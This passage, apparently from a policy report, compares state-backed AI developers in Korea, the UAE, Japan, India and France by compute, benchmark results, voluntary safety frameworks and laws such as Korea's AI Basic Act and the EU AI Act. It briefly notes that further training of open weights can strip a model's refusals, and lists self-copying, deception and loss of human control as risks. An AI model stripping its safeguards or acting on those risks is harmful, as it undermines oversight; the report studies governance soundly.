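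The leading companies spend far more. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The Korean state's total contribution to its frontier project, about $3.5 billion, would cover roughly one month of that. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Korea, because it will keep its chips for years and much of Anthropic's spending goes on serving customers. Even so, a Korean team with enough compute for one big run would have far less left over than the leading companies for the experiments that make such a run succeed.

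### How capable the models are

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines the results of about ten tests into a single score, its Intelligence Index. K-EXAONE scored 32 in January 2026, the best result in Korea and the seventh best among open-weight models worldwide, according to The Korea Times (2026). *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the top score, 51, on version 4.0 of the index, which was introduced around the same time.

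The company has since made the tests harder, so scores are comparable only within a version. On version 4.1.1, K-EXAONE scores 22 points and Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 60 (Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs K-EXAONE*). The Emirati K2-V2 scores 14 (Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE vs K2-V2*). A.X K2 has no score on the newer version 5.0.1 because it has no public API through which outside software can query it (Artificial Analysis' *A.X-K2 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석*).

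K-EXAONE is older than Kimi K3, which exaggerates the gap. LG's newer model narrows it less than its size would suggest. K-EXAONE 2.0 has more than three times as many parameters as the original, yet the results in LG AI Research's *K EXAONE 2.0 750B A37B* model card are mixed:

| Test | K-EXAONE | K-EXAONE 2.0 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 83.8 | 83.5 | 87.5 |
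| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 79.1 | 82.2 | 90.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 13.6 | 18.3 | 37.7 |
| HMMT February 2026 (contest mathematics) | 80.7 | 78.4 | 95.2 |

LG's research co-director, Lim Woo-hyung, conceded in August that the improvement might look modest, but called the larger model a necessary step because small models alone could not close the gap with the biggest technology companies (안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*). This explanation is plausible, since a team training at a new scale has to solve engineering problems before it sees the benefit, and LG had only a few months.

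The size of the gap also depends on the task. On a mathematics contest, the original K-EXAONE scored 92.8, close to the 93.1 scored by the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software, it scored 49.4 to DeepSeek's 73.1. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 29.0 to DeepSeek's 46.4. The last two tests matter most for safety, because breaking into a computer system draws on many of the same skills.

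### Models built on foreign bases

Most state-backed models are much further from the frontier than LG's. CNAS found in August 2026 that about two-thirds of the models that countries trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Only about 40 percent of the model projects in the CNAS index train from scratch, though that share is the highest so far.

Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's authors, breaks down the index's data to January 2026. Of 50 language-model projects, 40 disclosed how they were building their models. Seventeen trained from scratch, 19 adapted an existing open-weight model and four did both. Some projects adapted several models, making 36 uses in all, including 14 of Meta's Llama, seven of Mistral's models, six of Google's Gemma and five of Alibaba's Qwen.

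Saudi Arabia's ALLaM builds on Llama. The UAE's G42 and MBZUAI released K2-Think, one of the Gulf's best-known models, in September 2025. It builds on Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, although its makers rely on American chips.

The compute behind these models is hard to count. K2-Think has 32 billion parameters and is built on a model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series, which was trained on as many as 18 trillion tokens. By the formula, Alibaba used up to 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train the base model, more than twice what LG used for K-EXAONE. MBZUAI and G42 added comparatively little, so counting only their own training run would badly underestimate the compute behind K2-Think.

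A developer that adapts open models can produce a model only about as good as the best base it can get, and fewer strong open models may be available in future. Meta kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private in 2026 after an internal safety review. Before Meta added safeguards, the model had crossed the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological capabilities. Alibaba has also signalled a more closed approach, according to Consensus Drift. If companies stop releasing their best models openly, governments will have to choose between adapting older models and training their own.

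### Why compute and capability come apart

More compute did not always bring higher scores. K2-V2 took more than three times as much compute as K-EXAONE and scored eight points lower. SK Telecom's A.X K2 took about 15 percent less compute than its A.X K1, yet its average score across 14 tests was 32.2 percentage points higher, 안 and 서 reported. SK Telecom attributes the improvement to a smaller but better training set, with much more material on software engineering and multi-step tasks.

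The leading companies have also needed less compute than outsiders thought. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and in many cases far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning require so much of it.

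Reinforcement learning is one reason that pretraining compute is a poor guide to a model's capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores only 137.

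Better methods also lower the compute a given capability requires. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They first used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability follows

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Within families of Llama models that Meta trained in the same way, k averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell about sixfold a year (exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6).

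At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations at the end of 2024 would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ at the end of 2026. A single Korean team with 1,000 GPUs could reach that last figure. The estimate is very uncertain, because results for the three Llama families ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year, and the method assumes that improvements help small and large training runs equally.

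A state-backed developer could become more capable and still fall behind the frontier. Using the same data, Ho and colleagues found that better methods add about 0.3 points a year on their scale when compute is held constant. The frontier was rising by 0.55 points a year because the leading companies were also adding compute. A developer that copied every improvement but kept the same cluster would therefore advance a little over half as fast as the frontier.

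Assuming that a newcomer could copy every improvement is also optimistic. Some methods are public, and LG used several of them in K-EXAONE, but the leading companies keep much of their recent work secret. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), so a newcomer would probably need more compute than Anthropic's figures to get the same result.

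### Whether a model behind the frontier can be dangerous

There is a good case that these developers are, for now, too far behind to matter much for the most severe risks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download, beats K-EXAONE 2.0 on all six knowledge and mathematics tests in LG's comparison. A criminal who wants an open model for hacking therefore has little reason to choose K-EXAONE 2.0. Its release adds little to what attackers can already do, and the same is probably true of every model in the compute table above.

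A lag also gives defenders time. If the leading models find a software flaw first, the software's owners can fix it before anyone can use a weaker model with public weights to exploit it. This helps less when owners are slow to update their systems, and hardly at all with biological weapons, which have no equivalent of a software patch.

The argument from existing open models would fail if the Korean project met its target, because its winner would then have a model close to the best Chinese ones. If Chinese companies had closed their models by then, as Korea's science minister expects, a Korean open-weight model might be the most capable one anyone could download. The project would be most valuable to Korea in that case, but releasing the model's weights would also be most dangerous.

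Open release is already the norm among state-backed developers. Of the 50 projects in the January 2026 data, 37 had released weights, six more planned to, and only three were clearly closed. The licence for the first K-EXAONE forbade illegal and harmful uses and let LG order a user who broke its terms to destroy every copy. For the second version, LG AI Research switched to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without those limits on use. The change probably makes little difference to safety, since an attacker would ignore either licence.

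An open-weight model can become more capable after its release, because anyone with enough skill and compute can train it further, as MBZUAI and G42 did with Qwen 2.5. Such training can also stop a model from refusing harmful requests. LG's two safety tests for K-EXAONE measure how it handles harmful or sensitive requests, including attempts to trick it, but not how much it could help an attacker once someone has removed its refusals.

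The amount of compute a dangerous model needs therefore matters more than how far behind its developer is. Members of the forum LessWrong debated this after Anthropic's disclosure, in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The user who started the discussion worried that dangerous models might soon need so little compute that international agreements could not control them by monitoring large clusters. Vladimir Nesov, who writes there about AI hardware, replied that whether they could depends on when the dangerous capabilities appear. Nesov also pointed out that the phrase "most" Claude models leaves room for exceptions, and that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more than 10²⁶ operations.

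Nesov guessed that Fable 5, one of the two models the US government cut off in June, took roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If methods have since become about three times as efficient, a developer using them would need about 10²⁶ operations to match it. Korea's planned cluster could do that in about three weeks in FP8 or three months in BF16. The guess could easily be wrong, and the Korean winner would still have to work out methods that Anthropic has not published.

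A Korean model as good as Fable 5 would not be at the frontier. By November 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on its capability index, more than 16 points above Fable 5. But the Korean model might have much of the hacking ability that led Washington to restrict access. If the developer published the model's weights, no government could restrict access to it.

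## Which state-backed developers have made voluntary safety commitments

G42, Mistral, Naver and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which built Falcon 180B, have signed the main international pledge on severe AI risks. Of these four, only G42 has published a safety framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. None of the three developers that share Korea's public training chips has signed the pledge, and neither have HUMAIN, MBZUAI, Sarvam, SoftBank or Preferred Networks.

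### What the Seoul commitments ask

The British and Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Signatories agreed to assess the severe risks of their frontier models before deploying them and, where appropriate, during training. They also agreed to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable and to explain how they will keep their models below them. If they cannot reduce a model's risks enough, they agreed not to develop or deploy it. They promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

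Each company chooses its own thresholds and tests and faces no penalty for missing the deadline or ignoring the framework. A signatory should explain whether and how outsiders, such as governments or independent testers, take part in its assessments, but it doesn't have to involve them.

The commitments define frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. No state-backed model has met that test so far. Mistral comes closest, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses outside estimates to place its training compute below 10²⁶ operations.

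Korea's frontier project aims only to come close to the top Chinese models, so its winner could meet that goal with a model that is dangerous but falls outside the definition.

### Who has signed

Sixteen companies and institutes signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. Eleven of the twenty are American and three are Chinese. The other six come from middle powers: G42 and TII from the UAE, Naver and Samsung Electronics from Korea, Mistral from France, and Cohere from Canada. As of June 2026, the official list in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had not changed since 7 February 2025.

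The list of Seoul signatories does not match today's state programs well. The Korean government dropped Naver from its national model project in January 2026, and Samsung does not lead any of the remaining teams. In the UAE, MBZUAI, which built K2-V2, has not made the Seoul pledge itself, although G42's framework might cover K2-Think, which MBZUAI and G42 built together.

Timing explains why some developers did not sign at the May 2024 summit. HUMAIN did not exist yet, and India chose Sarvam to build a national model almost a year later. Both could still have joined afterward, as four other companies did.

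A developer can also do safety work without signing a voluntary commitment. LG AI Research, for example, tests whether its models refuse harmful requests, but it has not said what level of danger would lead it to hold a model back.

### What the signatories published

METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks the frameworks. By December 2025, ten months after the Paris deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral, TII and the Chinese company Zhipu among the six that had published nothing of the kind. In its press release, the UK government had singled out TII and Zhipu to show the pledge's reach.

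Samsung has published a framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on phones and other products. METR does not count it among the twelve, and a model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to pose a severe risk.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks the twelve frameworks for nine elements, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development. G42's framework is one of six that have all nine, along with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Naver's 2024 framework has five of the elements. It lacks capability thresholds, protection of model weights, conditions for halting development and a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing.

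| | G42 (2025) | Naver (2024) | Naver (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Biological weapons and offensive hacking | Loss of human control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons | Physical harm, economic harm and discrimination |
| Capability thresholds | Yes | No | No |
| When it tests | Throughout a model's life | Frontier models every three months, or when performance has risen sixfold | Before launch for the riskiest services, with further checks after launch |
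| If safeguards fall short | Restrict deployment or pause development | Withhold deployment | No stated rule |
| Outside checks | Annual external audits promised | Research partnerships | Advice from outside experts |

### How G42's framework works

G42 wrote its framework with METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit, and presented it at the Paris summit. A model crosses the biological threshold if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or if it helps design new weapons that could do substantially more damage. It crosses the hacking threshold if it can automate powerful attacks that could cause critical damage.

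G42 first tests its models on standard benchmarks relevant to each danger. If a G42 model scores lower than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitively below the threshold, G42 presumes its own model is below the threshold too. Otherwise it runs deeper tests, in which its staff try to bring out the model's full capabilities by retraining it, giving it tools and overcoming its refusals. G42 may also test models in the language they were built for, such as Arabic or Hindi.

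The presumption saves developers well behind the frontier a lot of work, and in most cases it is probably right. It gets harder to use as models improve, because a model like Meta's Muse Spark, which crossed the company's own "high risk" threshold before safeguards were applied, cannot serve as the safe comparison. If G42 matched the best open models, it would probably have to run the full tests.

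The results determine which of four levels of protection a model needs on each of two scales, deployment and security. At deployment level 2, even a determined user should not be able to get reliable weapons advice, and at level 4 the safeguards should withstand state-backed attackers. The security scale covers theft of the model's weights. G42 must restrict a model's release if it cannot reach the required deployment level, and pause further development if it cannot reach the required security level.

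The security scale also limits open release. The online summary of G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework* mentions open-source release only at level 1, for models without significant security risks. From level 2 upwards, G42 has to keep the weights away from malicious groups, which it cannot do after publishing them. This is the most useful rule in the framework for the problem of open weights, because it applies before release and regardless of how the model compares with the frontier.

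It is much harder to tell whether G42 follows these rules. G42 published its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* in October 2025, a month after K2-Think. The report describes committees, risk assessments and staff training at length, but gives no threshold result for any named model. It also includes autonomous decision-making among the risks that have thresholds, whereas the online summary lists autonomous operation only as a possible future addition.

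G42 relies mainly on internal oversight. One committee reviews frontier models, and a project it finds too risky does not proceed unless the team can reduce the risk. When G42 launched the framework in February 2025, it also promised annual external reviews, but its report eight months later still described the external audits as planned.

### How Naver's framework changed

Naver published its first framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after signing. Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) defined loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". Naver aimed to assess frontier models for this risk every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold, and suggested training compute as an indicator of performance.

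To limit misuse, Naver sorted systems by whether their purpose was general or special and by how much they needed safety guardrails. Naver would deploy a general-purpose system with little need for guardrails and monitor it afterwards, but would withhold one with a high need until it had added protections. It would offer a special-purpose system with little need for guardrails only to authorised users, and would not deploy one with a high need.

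These rules covered what staff should do with a dangerous system, but not how to recognise one. Naver did not specify how much help with a biochemical weapon would be too much, or what result in a quarterly assessment would stop a release. The tests Naver reported for HyperCLOVA X, its main family of models, used three Korean datasets on bias and sensitive questions. A public red-teaming event, in which participants tried to provoke harmful answers, covered seven topics, including cyberattacks, but neither the event nor the dataset tests measured whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe.

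Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, published on 7 July 2026, drops most of what connected the first version to the Seoul commitments. It has no loss-of-control category, no quarterly assessment and no class of system that Naver will not deploy. It defines nine kinds of risk by pairing each of three groups that need protection (users, the wider public and the AI service ecosystem) with each of three values (physical safety, economic value and freedom from unjust discrimination). Naver then rates each service by its field, reach and likely impact.

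Naver says it made the change because a single service may combine several models, some from other companies, and the same model can be harmless in one service and risky in another. Edaily, a Korean news outlet, also described the change as a move from individual models to services. This focus makes sense for a company whose main business is search and shopping. The new version also assigns an AI Safety Center, founded in March 2026, to guide and support the teams that run each service. The board still makes the final decisions, as it did in 2024.

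A service-level review is a poor way to catch the dangers that the Seoul commitments address. A model's ability to find software flaws comes from its training, and once the weights are public, people can use that ability without using a Naver service. Naver could return to frontier development, since the Korean government has opened the new project to companies outside the current competition. If it did, its published framework would provide no threshold for deciding whether the model was safe to release.

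### Japan's reports and the Delhi commitments

Japanese companies have mostly used a different channel, the voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed in October 2023 under the Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework for the code. Seven of the thirteen companies it named as early participants were Japanese, including SoftBank and Preferred Networks, the two companies linked to Japan's planned national model.

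A participant fills in a questionnaire about how it identifies risks, secures its systems, governs itself and informs the public, and the OECD publishes the answers. Under the code of conduct behind the questionnaire, developers are asked to consider severe risks, including whether their systems could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enable cyberattacks or copy themselves.

The reporting framework is weaker than the Seoul commitments because a company only has to describe what it does. It can report that it has no threshold for biological risk and remain a participant in good standing. The OECD does not check the answers against the company's models. Public answers are still useful because customers and journalists can compare them with the company's later conduct.

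The commitments made at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 are less directly about safety. Sarvam and several other Indian developers joined leading American companies in promising to share anonymised data on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs and skills. They also promised to improve tests of how well models work in different languages and cultures.

Neither promise requires a developer to test for dangerous capabilities or hold back a model. The work on languages could help indirectly, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Hindi. But a developer could keep both promises without checking whether its model does this.

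### The White House Accord

The most recent voluntary commitments are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

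The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. None is from a middle power, but two are involved in the Gulf's data centres. OpenAI is the main user of Stargate UAE, and SpaceX owns xAI, HUMAIN's partner in Saudi Arabia. An auditor could in principle examine how these two companies run their models there, but would have no reason to examine the models that G42 or HUMAIN train on their own chips.

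The Accord calls for an outside check, which the Seoul commitments leave optional. How useful that check is will depend on the January standards, because an auditor can confirm that a company follows its own procedures without testing whether its model can break into a power grid.

### Whether signing changed conduct

The table shows the Seoul list as of June 2026 and the frameworks METR had counted by December 2025, plus Naver's later revision.

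| Developer | Signed at Seoul | Framework for severe risks | Other voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 (UAE) | Yes | Yes, with capability thresholds | Says it follows the Hiroshima principles |
| Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | Yes | No | None known |
| MBZUAI (UAE) | No | No | None known |
| HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | No | No | None known |
| Naver (Korea) | Yes | Yes, without capability thresholds; refocused on services in 2026 | None known |
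| Samsung Electronics (Korea) | Yes | On-device AI only | None known |
| LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage (Korea) | No | No | None known |
| Mistral (France) | Yes | No | EU code of practice |
| Sarvam AI (India) | No | No | Delhi commitments |
| SoftBank, Preferred Networks (Japan) | No | No | Hiroshima reporting |

G42 is the best evidence that signing the pledge matters. G42 says its staff began work on its framework after the summit, and by METR's count the framework was as complete as those of the leading American companies. The pledge may not be the only cause, because G42 also wanted American approval to buy advanced chips, which gave it good reason to look trustworthy. Naver published its first framework so soon after the summit that the pledge very likely influenced the framework's timing and content.

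Elsewhere the effect is weak or absent. In February 2025 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, graded the original sixteen signatories on whether they had kept their promise. It gave none of them more than a B- and found that most, including Mistral, had fallen short, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

Seventeen months later, Mistral came last in *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a ranking of AI companies' safety practices by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. The other two companies with failing grades were xAI, which had signed at Seoul and published a framework, and DeepSeek, which had never signed. Outsiders can learn little about a company's practices from its signature or published framework.

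Reviewers for the index found that the leading American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Naver's revision came out the same week. A state-backed developer that models its policy on current frontier practice would therefore copy a weaker standard than the one available in 2024.

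There has also been little outside scrutiny. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that people hardly looked at what companies' safety plans contained or whether the companies followed them, and hoped this would change. There is still little to examine from the middle-power signatories. Outsiders cannot tell from what G42 and Naver have published about their tests whether either company has ever measured a released model against a severe-risk threshold.

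Each safety commitment also belongs to the company that signed it, so a new company would start with none, even if some of its shareholders had signed. Korea may create a special purpose company for its frontier model, and Japan plans to support a new company involving SoftBank and Preferred Networks.

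## Which laws reach state-backed developers

Of the governments behind these programs, only Korea has passed its own law requiring developers of very large AI models to assess and reduce the models' risks. A stricter European Union law covers France. The EU's duties start at 10²⁵ training operations and Korea's at 10²⁶. Korea's threshold is about fifty times the most that any Korean developer has disclosed using. Japan, India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia impose no such binding duty.

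### Korea's AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, along with a more detailed Enforcement Decree. Most of the Act's duties concern "high-impact AI", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025). High-impact systems are those that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in certain areas. CSET's translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists these areas, which include energy supply, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, hiring and lending. Companies that operate such systems must explain the results, allow for human intervention and document their safety measures, according to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

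Whether a system is high-impact depends on where people use it. A system that runs the power grid would probably qualify, even if the model inside it were quite weak, but a model would not qualify just because it could break into a power company's network.

A second set of duties covers generative AI and already applies to the models that LG, SK Telecom and Upstage offer to the public. Providers must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI and disclose when realistic images, video or audio are AI-generated. These disclosures help against deception but don't address dangerous capabilities.

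Article 32 comes closest to a frontier safety rule. It requires a company to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life, to set up a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to send the results to the science minister. The decree limits this duty to the largest systems. According to BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), a submission by a software industry lobby group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, a system must meet three conditions:

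- Its cumulative training compute is at least 10²⁶ operations.
- Its developer built it, and runs it, with the most advanced AI technology.
- It could do serious harm, on a wide scale, to people's lives, safety and basic rights.

The US government's International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, gives much the same three criteria.

Korea's frontier project aims only to come close to the best Chinese models, so the second condition could matter a great deal. If the ministry reads "most advanced" strictly, the winner could exceed 10²⁶ operations and still argue that Article 32 does not apply.

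Schwab and colleagues found that, of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, only Korea and the EU also let authorities designate a model as covered. In Korea this power is probably more useful for high-impact AI, because the government can add new areas by decree and the act has a procedure for confirming whether a system counts as high-impact. The power could not bring a smaller model under Article 32 if all three conditions must hold.

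### How Korea counts compute and punishes violations

In August 2026 the science ministry was consulting on a draft notice specifying how companies would carry out Article 32. The draft counts "any training-related computation", including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training to adapt an existing model). Companies could leave out computation that made no substantial contribution to the model's capabilities, but BSA complains that the draft does not define "substantial".

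Counting compute cumulatively makes it harder to avoid the threshold by building a model in stages. LG and Upstage both reused earlier models to build their latest ones. If a Korean developer trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and then used another 5 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the result would meet the compute condition.

The draft would also require a company to report a safety incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The company would then have to report on its initial response within seven days, and on the cause, the harm and its plan to prevent a repeat within another fifteen. BSA wants more time and a narrower definition of an incident. It also asked the ministry to delay the notice until a working group finishes the review of the act that it began in March 2026.

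The penalties are small. The ministry can order a company to suspend or correct what it is doing and fine it up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, if it disobeys, according to Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*. The budget proposal for the frontier project allowed more than twelve times that amount for each chip. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that the fine would mean little to most medium-sized and large companies.

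The ministry is generally putting off investigations and even these fines during a grace period of at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life. The period could end in January 2027, just before the ministry chooses the winner of the frontier project, or the ministry could extend it.

Opinion in Korea is split on whether the act is too strict or too weak. When the ministry published the draft decree in November 2025, civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent" while companies warned that it would make them less competitive, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). In a survey of 101 Korean AI startups a month later, 98 percent did not feel ready to comply. For severe risks, at least, the civil society groups are closer to the truth, because no Korean model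 is known to be near the threshold for Article 32.

Companies also still struggle to work out their duties under the act. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Korean firm Bae, Kim & Lee, said in November 2026 that the act does not make clear who bears which duty. Kang added that it lacks adequate procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

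### What the EU AI Act requires of Mistral

EU law applies directly in France, so the main rules for Mistral come from the EU's AI Act of 2024. The act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many products. Providers of such models must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models, but providers of most open-weight models are exempt from these two duties.

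Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities are advanced enough, or whose reach is wide enough, to cause serious harm across the EU. Under Article 51, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose this risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The provider can try to show that the model lacks such advanced capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as test results and the number of users.

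Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model, and the computers that hold it, against theft and attack.

A provider that publishes its model's weights must still meet all of these requirements. The law does not require outside testing, so a developer can evaluate its own model.

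The act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties. A code of practice published in July 2025 supplies much of it, and Mistral has signed the code. Its safety chapter covers risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, report on the model to the AI Office before release, and not go ahead if the risk is too high. The code also includes human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Schwab and colleagues found such testing in only one other instrument, the British safety institute's description of its own methods.

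The code's legal force is limited. A provider can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but only an official European technical standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. The EU has also removed the Commission's power to make a code apply to everyone, as Schwab and colleagues point out. A developer that has not signed must still obey Article 55 but can propose its own way of doing so.

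Mistral has to follow the safety chapter today only if one of its models counts as having systemic risk. Mistral does not publish its training compute, so outsiders cannot work this out from its own documents. It has also not published a safety framework, which breaks its promise at Seoul. This does not show that it has broken EU law, because the code generally lets companies send their frameworks to the AI Office without publishing them in full.

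The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and order the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure is roughly 870 times the largest Korean fine.

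These powers may be hard to use. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and points out that the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of the act. Mistral might also be a difficult target because European governments want it to succeed as an alternative to American companies.

### When an adapted model counts as a new one

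Many state-backed models are modified versions of another developer's model, so it matters who is responsible for the modified version. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if it used more than a third of the original model's training compute to modify it. If the original took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁵.

Very few companies that adapt models would reach that level. The rule spares small firms from documenting a model they did not build. It also means a company could use a small amount of compute to remove a model's refusals, or to make it better at hacking, without taking on a provider's duties.

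Under Korea's draft notice, a company that substantially modifies a model and brings it within Article 32 takes on every duty in that article. Suppose a base model took 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and a second company added 0.6 × 10²⁵. The total would be just over the 10²⁶ threshold, so the second company could become responsible for the whole model after adding about 6 percent to the original compute. In the EU, the same change would be far too small to make the second company a provider.

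BSA objects that this puts the burden on the company that knows least about how the model was made, while the original developer has no duties under Article 32 because its own model falls below the threshold. The complaint is reasonable, because a company that fine-tunes a model usually cannot see the original developer's training data or test results. But it can still test the finished model for dangerous capabilities. The Korean rule would be fairer, and probably more useful, if it required that test and left questions about the original training to the original developer.

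### Japan, India and the Gulf

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act calls on companies to cooperate with government policy and allows the government to investigate harm and give advice. It imposes no fines and does not require a developer to test a model before release. Schwab and colleagues found Japanese instruments in all four areas of AI governance they studied, but none of them is binding law.

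Non-binding guidance can still influence companies in Japan. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". A 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI also requires suppliers to pass checks before release and again after a major update. SoftBank or the new national model company would have to follow it to sell to the government, but not to release a model to everyone else.

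India's AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, recommend requiring human approval before AI systems take critical actions on their own, and testing whether people can keep a system under control. These measures address the severe risk of losing control of AI more directly than anything in Korea's act, which does not name that risk. But the guidelines are voluntary, so Sarvam can ignore them without breaking the law. A committee report on AI in finance has also proposed independent audits and red-teaming, but India has not turned those proposals into rules.

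The UAE's advisory AI ethics principles say that AI systems should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. The stronger rules come from bodies that already supervised particular businesses. The central bank's 2026 guidance calls for banks and other licensed firms to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own laws, has set up a certification scheme for AI under its data protection rules.

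These rules barely apply to the main Emirati developers. G42, MBZUAI and TII are all in Abu Dhabi, outside the Dubai zone, and the central bank supervises financial firms. A bank might ask G42 for a security review before buying its services, but the review would not cover whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority has published ethics principles and guidelines on generative AI, which are also advisory. The kingdom's personal data law is binding and limits how HUMAIN can use information about people. No Saudi law appears to require HUMAIN to test a model for dangerous capabilities or report an incident involving one.

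### How rare binding duties are

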